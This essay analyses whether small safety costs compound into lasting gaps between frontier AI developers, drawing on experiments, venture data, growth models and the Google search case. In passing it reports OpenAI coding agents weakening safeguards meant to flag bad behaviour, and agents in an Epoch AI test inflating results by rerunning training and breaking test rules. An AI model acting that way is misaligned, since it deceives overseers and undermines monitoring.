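Companies that attract funding often go on to succeed, but this may be because investors picked the better companies. In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues avoided this problem by giving out early success at random. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes their experiments on four websites. On Kickstarter, where people donate to projects they like, the researchers chose 200 new, unfunded projects and gave money to a random 100. Other people later donated to 70 percent of the projects that were given money and 39 percent of the rest. Projects given money received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the others.

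One gift therefore attracted 1.38 extra donations. If each donation, including the extra ones, directly attracted the same number of others, that number would be 0.58, since 0.58 + 0.58² + 0.58³ + … ≈ 1.38. The feedback was strong, but each round of donations was smaller than the one before.

Help given at random also worked on the other sites. Product reviews that the researchers had rated as very helpful later received an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other people, compared with 11.4 for similar reviews. Wikipedia editors who received an award from the researchers later received more awards from fellow editors. Adding a dozen signatures to petitions on Change.org had less effect. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* describes a larger experiment on that site by van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues. They posted 400 petitions and found that more initial signatures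 led to more later ones, but the effect was small.

The researchers also tested larger gifts on Kickstarter. Without a gift, 32 percent of projects attracted a donation. One gift raised this to 74 percent and four gifts to 87 percent, but the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. The extra gain was small partly because a project's chance of attracting a donation cannot exceed 100 percent. Still, most of the benefit came from having any support at all, and frontier developers already have plenty. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about two companies that have each raised tens of billions of dollars and differ by 2 percent. National Geographic also pointed out that, outside experiments, early advantages may go to slightly better competitors, in which case feedback would amplify small differences in quality as well as luck.

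Evidence from professional investors covers much larger sums. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied American venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. The data covered 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where Samila works. They counted an investment as a major success if the company later held an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A firm with one more IPO than another among its first ten investments had an IPO rate at least 1.6 percentage points higher on its later investments, an 8 percent improvement relative to the average rate of about 20 percent.

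Much of the early success seems to have been luck. When Nanda and colleagues compared only investments in the same industry, state, year and stage of company growth, the 8 percent advantage fell to 4.3 percent. To remove skill from the comparison, they predicted each firm's early success from how well other firms had done with similar investments. This predicted success was followed by just as much later success. Firms with a good start were no better than others at choosing new industries or regions, but they joined larger groups of investors and could invest later, when a company's prospects were clearer. Their early success had evidently given them access to better deals.

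The lead nevertheless shrank. One extra IPO in ten investments is a lead of 10 percentage points, but only about 1.6 points, or 16 percent of the lead, carried over to later investments, and even that faded over a decade or more. The study covers investors, not the companies they fund, so we can't use the 16 percent as an estimate for AI developers. It does show that chance success can affect experts' decisions for years without the gap growing.

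### What investors in AI have followed

If investors paid for model rank, valuations should rise when a developer takes the lead and fall when the developer loses it. The table compares valuations with annualised revenue. The figures for September 2025 and for February and March 2026 come from the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Developer | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
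|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation doubled between September and February, although in late 2025 its best model scored slightly below those of Google and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. Revenue explains the increase better than model scores do. Between September and May, Anthropic's revenue rose more than ninefold and its valuation fivefold, so its valuation rose about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent increase in revenue. Investors had evidently expected some of this growth. But revenue growth is not the whole explanation, because in March investors paid more per dollar of OpenAI's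 revenue than they had paid for Anthropic's in February, even though Anthropic was growing faster.

The third quarter of 2026, when weaker models probably slowed Anthropic's growth, was a better test of whether funding follows rank. Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent when the quarter's revenue became known, according to Mowshowitz, though traders already knew about the weaker models. Less than a month later, Anthropic held the largest IPO on record, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each and raising roughly $81 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

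Trading was volatile from the start. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at about $97. Anthropic would have raised nearly $14 billion more if it had sold the 980 million shares at that price. A later rise helps a company's budget only if the company sells more shares, pays staff in shares or can borrow more cheaply. The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and by 4 December they were about 45 percent above $83. Anthropic's prospects are unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

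Even the company's value on the first day is uncertain. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing value about $400 billion below the one CBS's figures imply, presumably because the two reports count different sets of shares. The table uses the value at the start of trading, from Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

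General sentiment also affected the price. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible limits on data centres after the Democrats' election victory. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had resigned in a scandal the week before Anthropic's flotation. Investors had once expected a valuation of $2 trillion, at which the same shares would have raised about $30 billion more.

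A fall in the whole sector does not by itself widen the gap between two developers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) predicts that investors will use Anthropic's gross margin as the benchmark for OpenAI, so bad news from one company could also make capital more expensive for the other. The gap widens if only one developer has raised its money before the market falls. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) suggests that it may find it harder to justify its price. If growth is still slow and OpenAI has to cut its compute plans after a disappointing IPO, that would be much better evidence of reflexivity than one company's share price.

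Whether one developer's funding comes at another's expense is disputed. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into two large AI IPOs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the order mattered little, since investors already knew both companies well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic still raised more than that five months later.

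### Laggards that raised large sums

xAI is difficult to explain if funding simply follows rank. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, more than its original target, although it earned far less from its models than OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that is behind needs more money to catch up, and investors may give it that money if they trust its founder or expect a higher return from a cheaper company. Chip suppliers and cloud companies may also want more than one large customer. Funding of this kind is part of catch-up and makes gaps smaller.

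SpaceX's flotation is weaker evidence, because its $1.75 trillion valuation also covered a successful rocket business. Its deal to rent servers to Anthropic is more informative. The State of AI reports that the deal runs through 2029. Investors funded the owner of xAI, a lagging developer, and some of the resulting compute now serves Anthropic, a leader. The money evidently did not bring xAI enough customers or good enough research projects to justify keeping all the chips.

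These examples leave out developers that fell behind and could not raise enough money. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and most of its staff moved to Microsoft the following year. The world's richest man backed xAI, so a careful developer without such a backer should not assume that investors will pay for it to catch up.

### Whether investors could see a small safety cost

A safety cost of 2 percent would be almost impossible to find in a developer's valuation. PitchBook calculates that a price of $965 billion is justified if Anthropic's revenue reaches $345 to $450 billion in 2030. Two percent of that revenue is $7 to $9 billion, while the range is $105 billion wide. The cost would also be hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. According to Stan, the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion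 of losses to Anthropic having to revalue notes it had issued to investors as its own value rose.

Investors might notice a safety cost if it reduces a developer's gross margin enough. PitchBook puts Anthropic's margin in the second quarter at about 44 percent, so each dollar of revenue cost 56 cents to provide. Suppose all of that cost is compute and Anthropic does not raise its prices. Safeguards that added 1 percent to compute would lower the margin to 43.4 percent. That change is smaller than the uncertainty in PitchBook's estimate, so investors might not notice it. Safeguards that added 20 percent, as OpenAI's new monitoring does, would lower the margin to 32.8 percent. PitchBook estimates that a margin below 35 percent would make the company worth 70 to 81 percent less than $965 billion.

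Investors can also see individual decisions. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Paying slightly more for compute attracts much less attention than turning down the US government. Developers have reason to keep such small costs from attracting attention, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

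How much a visible safety cost matters depends partly on whether investors believe such costs compound. In the earlier example, a 2 percent cost in every model generation led to a compute shortfall of 4 to 40 percent after ten generations, depending on the loop gain. Investors who expect the larger shortfall will value the careful developer much lower today. If they refuse to fund it on terms it can accept, they will help cause the gap they feared, even if customers would hardly have noticed the difference.

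## AI models that speed up their developer's own research

Before any customer or investor sees a better model, the developer's researchers can use it to write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs, which speeds up work on the next model. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that no AI system can yet design its own successor without human help, according to The Decoder. But models already do part of the work. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

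Safety measures slow this loop when a developer monitors its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), makes researchers wait before using a new model, or withholds compute from research. These slowdowns are hard to avoid entirely. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

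OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company confined its new model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while compute for other models rose by 17 percent and made up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that total compute fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction may still have slowed research by more than that, because researchers may learn less about the next model from experiments on weaker ones.

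### Three growth regimes

Let A be the efficiency of a developer's algorithms, and suppose that

growth rate of A = k·A^ρ

Here k is research effort, and ρ describes how past progress affects later progress. If ρ is negative, the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the help from better AI, and growth slows. If ρ is zero, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. If ρ is positive, growth keeps accelerating, and A becomes infinite in the equation on a particular date. Safety measures that take a share τ of research effort lower k to (1−τ)k.

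With constant research effort, the careful developer follows the same path as its rival in all three cases, but takes 1/(1−τ) times as long to reach each point. If τ is 2 percent, the careful developer needs 102 days to make the progress its rival makes in 100. The cases differ in how much capability the rival gains in those extra days.

When ρ is negative, the careful developer's efficiency settles at (1−τ)^(1/|ρ|) times its rival's. A 2 percent safety cost leaves it 4 percent behind if ρ is −0.5 and 18 percent behind if ρ is −0.1. The limit is the same if both developers increase their research effort at the same rate.

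When ρ is zero, the gap in the logarithm of A grows by τk every year. If the rival's algorithms become six times as efficient every year, the careful developer falls about 3.5 percent further behind each year and is 30 percent behind after ten years.

When ρ is positive, the gap eventually grows without limit. In the table, where ρ is 0.5 and τ is 2 percent, the rival's efficiency would become infinite after two years.

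| Time left before the rival's efficiency becomes infinite | Rival's improvement since the start | Rival's efficiency divided by the careful developer's | Careful developer's delay in reaching the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 1.04 | 7 days |
| 73 days | 100-fold | 1.4 | 13 days |
| 30 days | 590-fold | 2.2 | 14 days |
| 7 days | 11,000-fold | 9.4 | 15 days |
| 1 day | 530,000-fold | 240 | 15 days |

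On the last date, the careful developer is 240 times worse than its rival, although it is never more than about 15 days behind. The gap is that large because the rival improves enormously in those 15 days.

The delay is a better guide than the gap on a given date if both developers eventually reach the same level. No technology improves forever, and if algorithms stopped improving after a 1,000-fold gain, the gap would peak at 2.6-fold and vanish two weeks later. The gap on a given date matters more if the leader can do something irreversible in those two weeks, such as signing most large customers to multi-year contracts or gaining a decisive military advantage.

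### How fast improvements get harder to find

The sign of ρ depends partly on r, the exponent introduced earlier for the returns to all the research a developer has ever done. If AI does all the research and the amount of research rises in proportion to A, then ρ = 1 − 1/r, so growth accelerates when r is above 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to measure such returns. The estimate of r for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, was about 0.8, but related estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) drew on this work and concluded that r for AI is probably above 1. Davidson later used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If all research is automated, that range gives values of ρ from −1.5 to 0.72, which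 allow for either a small permanent gap or an explosive one.

These estimates come from periods when the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. Better AI would add research labour without adding chips. In Tadepalli's model, where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, ρ becomes 0.55 − 1/r if AI supplies all the labour and compute stays fixed. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 1.8. If r is 1.2, a 2 percent safety cost puts the careful developer behind by a gap that levels off at 7 percent, roughly triple the 2.4 percent gap if AI did not help with research.

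Tadepalli's formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 1 in his formula. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits the speed of research. With the same weights, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up research at most 24-fold if the elasticity is 0.8, and only 2.2-fold if it is 0.5.

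Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic calculation gave 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The estimate fell to about zero when they allowed for experiments becoming more expensive as the best models grew. In that case, extra researchers would add nothing without extra chips. With data on only four companies, the estimate depends almost entirely on what is assumed about which experiments researchers need to run.

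Davidson doubts that a shortage of compute will stop an acceleration early on. Researchers can often test ideas on small models, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and very capable AI could choose experiments more carefully than people do. But some improvements only show up at large scale, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.

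The dispute affects which safety costs a developer should avoid. If compute limits research and labour cannot replace it, then moving 10 percent of research compute into safety slows progress by 10 percent, rather than the 4.6 percent in Tadepalli's model. In that case, using a slightly weaker internal model would hardly slow research.

### Measurements inside the developers

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers'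 models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff are more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

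In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), by contrast, says that OpenAI's July models did not reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

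METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast this loop could widen a gap. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7-fold in a year. Suppose a second developer gets help only from its own models and follows the same path a few days behind. The capability gap between the two would then grow about 1.7-fold over the year, while a lag of 12 days would shrink only to 11. If all the acceleration had come from outside and helped both developers equally, the lag would have halved.

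If each round of feedback takes a year, this implies a loop gain of 1.7, and the gap would grow unless catch-up closed more than 40 percent of it each year. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the acceleration, the loop gain would be about 1.3, and catch-up would have to close about a quarter of the gap each year. Both loop gains are probably too high, because the leader's next improvements will be harder to find. Even so, research is a more likely source of compounding than revenue, whose loop gain is probably below 1 at present.

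OpenAI's figures measure research activity more than progress. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute had grown too. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

A second report, in November, estimated how often agents finished research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If the trend is accurate, agents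 from a developer 12 days behind would complete about 45 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46 percent.

The same report includes a survey that suggests a smaller speed-up than METR's. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents, EconoTimes reports. In Tadepalli's model, losing that much compute slows research by 15 percent, and losing that many people slows it by 24 percent. The agents would therefore have to speed up research by 17 to 32 percent to offset the loss. Researchers may have been comparing frontier agents with older ones rather than with none, which would make the total benefit larger. They were also answering a hypothetical question about their own teams, and few people have worked in the same team both with and without agents.

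### Whole research projects

Speeding up tasks is different from automating research, because the tasks that agents cannot do take up a growing share of the remaining time. If agents did 60 percent of researchers' work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would move at most 2.5 times as fast. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents could do an entire research project.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment,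 but only 15 percent after allowing for slower training and removing gains that came from breaking the test's rules. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, although they acknowledged in their notes that this was misleading. A developer that relied on such agents would have to check their work. A less careful developer might save time by skipping the checks but build on false results. In this case, oversight is part of good research, and the careful developer may lose nothing by it.

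Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but it did not fully match the original, so coming up with an idea was not the only obstacle.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less clearly defined task. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers like conference submissions. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

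The agents had spent less than half of their model budgets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and when AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches. But even a much more sympathetic reader would probably have rejected the papers, because their conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

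Together the two experiments suggest that people still supply much of the judgement in AI research. As long as they do, a slightly weaker internal model slows some of the work, but the quality of the developer's researchers and its choice of projects probably matter more.

### Forecasts and the pace of organisations

Newer models may soon make these results out of date. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one developer's research, so the forecast could change considerably if that estimate is wrong. If such AI were a year away for the fastest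 developer, one progressing 2 percent more slowly would get it about a week later, and one progressing 10 percent more slowly would get it about 41 days later.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. All three also worked with Kirgis on the test of open-ended research.

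Their argument concerns society as a whole, but developers are organisations too. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed a human to intervene at least once. But some of the company's habits are changing quickly. Fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help them with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. If human decisions do limit how fast research moves, a safety rule that makes researchers wait a week for approval could slow progress more than a monitoring system that makes their agents slightly worse.

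### What rivals can buy and what stays private

The calculation from METR's figures assumed that each developer uses only its own models. In practice, developers sell models much like the ones their researchers use, so a lagging developer can buy access to the leader's. This limits how far its research tools can fall behind, but it does little for a close rival. If the leader uses a model internally for 60 days before selling it, a developer 12 days behind already has a better model than the one the leader sells. Buying the leader's model becomes worthwhile only if the gap grows to about 60 days.

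The real delay varies. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on Astra by July 2026, and Epoch AI could test the released model by October. But a model still in training may not help researchers much, so the useful head start was probably shorter than the gap between those dates.

Price also limits sharing. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A rival would have to pay roughly that much, while OpenAI pays only for the computing. If OpenAI's costs were 56 percent of its prices, as PitchBook estimates for Anthropic, the rival would pay nearly 1.8 times as much for the same help. The difference is smaller when chips are scarce, because the seller then gives up sales whenever its own researchers use the model. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that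 large budgets for running agents, like early access, could compound a research advantage. If so, a developer that loses revenue because of a safety cost would also have less AI help with its research.

A developer can keep discoveries made with its models private even while selling the models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This suggests that Anthropic believes it has knowledge that would help its rivals, though it doesn't show how long such secrets last.

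Access to public models would help a lagging developer less if research accelerated sharply. In the example with ρ at 0.5, when a year remains, the leader's internal algorithms are 1.4 times as efficient as they were 60 days earlier. When 30 days remain, they are nine times as efficient as they were 60 days earlier. Leaders might also stop selling their best models once those models were worth more for research than for revenue, leaving a lagging developer with only its own models.

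## User data as an advantage: web search and AI models

Customers give an AI developer data as well as money. A conversation with a chatbot records what the user wanted and often whether the answer was good. If the developer uses these conversations to improve its next model, a safety measure that drives away some users also slows the improvement of its models. The best evidence on this effect comes from web search, where a US court examined how much user data contributed to Google's dominance.

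### When more data widens a lead

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish two ways of learning from customers. In across-user learning, data from some customers improves the product for everyone. For example, a search engine can use past clicks to learn which page most people want when they misspell a name. In within-user learning, data from one customer improves the product only for that customer, who then becomes less likely to leave, much as if there were a switching cost. Losing a few customers could worsen an AI developer's model by reducing the data available for across-user learning.

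In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price over successive periods, and each firm's product improves along a learning curve as it gathers data. The shape of the curve matters a great deal. In the table, the leader always has twice as much data as the laggard, and N is the number of users, in millions, whose data a firm has.

| Users (leader / laggard) | Quality gap if each million users adds 1 point | Quality gap if each doubling adds 10 points | Quality gap if quality is 100 × N / (N + 1) |
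|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 million | 5 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 20 / 10 million | 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 40 / 20 million | 20 | 10 | 2.3 |

On the steep curve, where each additional million users improves the product as much as the last, the gap keeps doubling. On the curve that flattens fastest, the laggard gains on the leader even though the leader collects twice as much new data. The economist Joshua Gans has made the same point. The laggard also has more reason to offer discounts, because on the flattening curve another million users would at first improve its product by 2.4 points but the leader's by only 0.8.

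*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) has a more pessimistic result. In its model, data lowers the cost of improving a product, and two firms repeatedly decide how much to spend on improvements. The firm with fewer users pays more for each improvement, so it makes fewer and loses more users. Under very mild conditions, the market tips towards a monopoly, and then neither firm has much reason to innovate. The firms can avoid this by sharing their data. Whether AI developers face the same danger depends largely on whether extra data still makes improvements cheaper for a company that already has hundreds of millions of users.

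### Google's queries and clicks

The US Justice Department and nearly every state sued Google in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. His opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), describes how a search engine uses data. Google records which results people click, how long they hover over them, and how quickly they come back to try another. Its ranking system, Navboost, keeps a record of which pages people chose after each query. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect as much. Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices.

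The difference is greatest for rare queries. An economist who testified for the government compared 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93 percent had been entered only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. On mobile devices the figures were 98.4 and 1 percent. Extra data can keep improving the answers to rare queries long after it has stopped helping with common ones, because one more search for a phrase already entered a million times adds almost nothing, while the third search for an unusual phrase may add a lot. Rare queries make up about a third of Google's traffic, according to a company document cited in the court's later ruling on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

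A computer scientist also testified that a search engine with very little data improves faster and faster as it gets more, until its progress starts to slow. If he is right, the learning curve is S-shaped, and a newcomer can be stuck at the bottom while two large companies near the top differ very little. In its 2024 ruling, the District Court accepted that returns to data eventually diminish but concluded that nobody had established where this begins.

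Mehta described how data, money and distribution reinforce one another in search:

1. More user data improves the search results.
2. Better results attract more users and help the company earn more from each search.
3. More users and better-targeted advertisements attract more advertisers.
4. More advertisers bring in more revenue.
5. The company spends the revenue on development and on payments to browser and phone makers, which bring in more users and data.

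Google replied that data matters much less than it used to. Its older ranking systems learned from up to a trillion examples, while newer ones need about a billion, and it built some of its language models without any user data. The court agreed that the need for data had fallen. But Google still used the older systems alongside the newer ones, and no witness testified that language models could replace user data.

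Google's expert Edward Fox also tried to measure the effect directly. He retrained several of Google's ranking systems using an amount of data estimated to match Bing's, ran them on a sample of mobile queries, and had people score the results. By his calculation, the difference in data explained only 2.9 percent of the quality gap between Google and Bing.

Mehta gave the experiment little weight. He found it odd that Google had not followed up a result that could have saved it so much storage, but Google's inaction is weak evidence that the result was wrong. His better objection was that Google had needed vast amounts of data to design those ranking systems. Fox measured what Google would lose if its data shrank now, which may be far less than what a newcomer lacks. But Fox's measurement is more relevant to a safety cost, because a frontier developer that loses 2 percent of its users keeps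 the methods it has developed and still learns from 98 percent as much new data.

### Independent tests of search data

Klein and colleagues (2022), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, examined whether some search engines are better because of their algorithms or their data. They worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. When Cliqz had enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the differences in quality came from less popular queries. The researchers then kept Cliqz's algorithm the same and varied how much data it could use, which confirmed the pattern. This suggests that a lack of data can hold back a small company even if it has a good algorithm.

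*Complementarities in Learning from Data* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2023) used records from Yahoo to show that the quality of results for a search term rose as more people searched for it, and rose faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people's earlier searches. If two search engines had the same number of users, the one with more data on each user would therefore improve faster.

These studies measure quality, but data feedback also requires users to move to the better product. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this with desktop users. Requiring Google users to make an active choice between search engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Other Google users accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of them then preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed users'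 default from Google to Bing, many did not change it back. Many users evidently stayed with Google out of inattention or because they underestimated Bing.

The same researchers estimated what would happen if Bing had Google's data on rare queries. According to a footnote in the District Court's 2025 ruling, they estimated that users would click on a result in 24.8 percent of cases instead of 23.5 percent, and that Bing's market share would change by roughly one percent. By comparison, Allcott and colleagues estimate that correcting users' beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

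We can use these figures to estimate the loop gain very roughly. Google collects about 16 times as much data as Bing, so with Google's data added to its own, Bing would have about 17 times as much as it has now. Suppose this raised Bing's share of queries by a full percentage point, from 6 to 7 percent. Bing would get about a sixth more queries from a 17-fold increase in data, which implies a loop gain of about 0.05. If a safety cost drove away 2 percent of a company's users, data feedback of this strength would eventually raise the loss to only 2.1 percent.

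The true figure could be higher for a small company whose quality still improves quickly with more data. Allcott and colleagues called the estimate of market share speculative, and it covers only desktop computers, where Bing already came close to Google in quality. Mehta noted that Bing might gain more on mobile devices, where it had only 1.3 percent of queries. But the loop gain would have to be about twenty times higher for data alone to make a gap grow without limit.

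### Paid defaults

If data feedback is that weak, something else must have kept Google so far ahead. In its 2024 ruling, the District Court put much of the emphasis on default placement. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make its search engine the one people get unless they change a setting. In 2021 these payments totaled $26.3 billion, almost four times Google's other search-specific costs combined and more than twice Bing's advertising revenue in 2022. Half of all US queries went through the defaults these contracts covered.

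In a 2020 test, Google deliberately made its search results worse for about three months, by an amount equivalent to losing twice the information in Wikipedia. Search revenue fell by less than 1 percent, which suggests that users respond little to quality. Google's head of search quality warned that a much larger decline might drive people away faster, and three months is a short time for habits to change. Still, the result does not fit easily with the second step of Mehta's loop, in which better results attract more users.

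Apple's choice of a default search engine helps explain how quality could still matter. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive responsible for the contract, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing, because Bing's results were not good enough. More than 65 percent of searches on Apple devices go through the default in Safari, Apple's browser. A difference in quality that few users would act on could therefore decide which company gets the contract, and with it a huge number of users.

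Users do not always keep the default search engine. Google has an 80 percent share of searches on Windows computers, although Microsoft installs its own browser there with Bing as the default. When Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default in its Firefox browser in 2014, most users switched back to Google. Defaults seem to protect a strong product much more than they help a weak one. Microsoft's default still helps Bing, since people who stay with Microsoft's browser use Bing for about 80 percent of their searches.

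AI developers have begun to make similar deals. Apple started building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, and Google has an agreement with Samsung to distribute its Gemini app. If a developer came to get most of its users through such deals, a small safety cost could matter a great deal if it lost the developer a single contract. A developer that sells mainly to businesses is less exposed to this risk.

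### The order to share data

Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google could keep paying for default placement but could no longer demand exclusivity. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors a single copy of part of its index of web pages, and at least two releases of the query and click data it uses to build Navboost and some other ranking systems. Google can keep the ranking systems themselves secret.

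Protecting users' privacy may remove much of the benefit of sharing search data with rivals. A search for a rare disease from a small town can identify the person who typed it, even without a name. One way to prevent this is to release a query only if enough people have made it. But this filter removes rare queries, which rivals need most. When Google released data under a European law, its privacy filters excluded 99 percent of queries.

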